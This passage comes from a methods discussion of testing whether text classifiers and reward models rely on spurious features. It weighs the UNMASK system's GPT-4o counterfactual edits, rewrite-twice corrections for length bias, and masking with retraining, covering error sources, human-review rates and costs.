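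Rewriting twice removes the error only if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the edit and their effect on the reward simply adds to the attribute's effect. When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than a plain comparison of long and short answers had suggested. The lengths that UNMASK links to rejection in RewardBench2 may likewise affect a reward model's scores less than the odds ratios suggest.

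### What else the edits change

UNMASK rewrites each text only once and has no paraphrases for comparison. This matters most for the three features based on shared words, which also have the largest effects. To remove the overlap, GPT-4o has to replace much of the wording, and the new sentence may be harder to understand. Paraphrases that change as many words but keep the overlap would show how much of the 11 to 15 points is due to the overlap itself.

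The original pairs also come from the classifier's training data and already have the associated label. A classifier is likely to be unusually confident about its training texts, so almost any new wording could lower the label's probability. The tiny effects on sentiment suggest that the problem is small for that task, but it may be larger for others.

By default, GPT-4o also removes several features at once if they occur in the same text. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this makes the measured effect an upper bound for each feature. On CivilComments, they also removed one feature at a time, and all of the ten features except interjections were still confirmed for BERT.

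An edit can also remove too little. In the paper's worked example, the hypothesis is that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one" knows the style. GPT-4o rewrote it so that the temples "cannot" take that form because the style is "unknown". The hypothesis is still negative, but the code accepted the edit because the rule for negation lists "can't" and not "cannot". If BERT responds to negation in general, such edits will make its reliance on negation look smaller than it is.

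Language models both write and check the edits, so they could share mistakes. Ravuru and Srivastava used models from different developers to reduce this risk, and a human reviewer examined 100 accepted edits. The correct label stayed the same in 94, including 45 of 50 on MNLI. With so few examples, the true rate for MNLI could be from about 79 to 96 per cent. If 10 per cent of edits change the correct label and the classifier's predictions change accordingly, this alone could lower the average probability by up to 10 points, which is as large as many of the measured effects. But the five MNLI failures were borderline, such as replacing "never" with "rarely", so their influence was probably smaller.

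*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes perfect counterfactual edits of text as intractable and uses approximate ones from a language model instead. Replacing a name is easier, because a program can do it without rewriting anything else. But UNMASK is unlikely to find most names, because its instructions are to find patterns that occur in several texts of a batch. A person mentioned in 4 of every 1,000 texts would appear in three or more texts in fewer than one in a thousand batches of 40. Counting entities and labels is a better way to choose names for editing.

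Rules also can't capture everything a classifier may use. Ravuru and Srivastava mention topic and style as shortcuts that their system cannot find.

### Edits compared with masking

An edited text contains no unfamiliar placeholders. If it also reads naturally and still fits its label, a change in the classifier's answer is easier to interpret than a change after masking.

Masking takes little work when the role fillers are already marked, though retraining a classifier for every setting takes time. Swapping names also takes little work, but edits from a language model cost money. Ravuru and Srivastava paid about $7 to write and check the edits for MNLI, and could reuse them for both classifiers and every training run. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. Checking a large sample by hand would probably cost more than either.

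Researchers can test whether an existing classifier depends on a feature by editing that feature in the text without retraining. Masking with retraining instead tests whether a new classifier can do without the feature. For the senator with 40 headlines, researchers would first need to set aside any headline that a new name would make false, such as one that also gives her state. They could then replace every mention of her in the remaining headlines with the names of 50 other senators in turn, and compare the average change in the probability of anger with the change after paraphrases that alter the same number of words.
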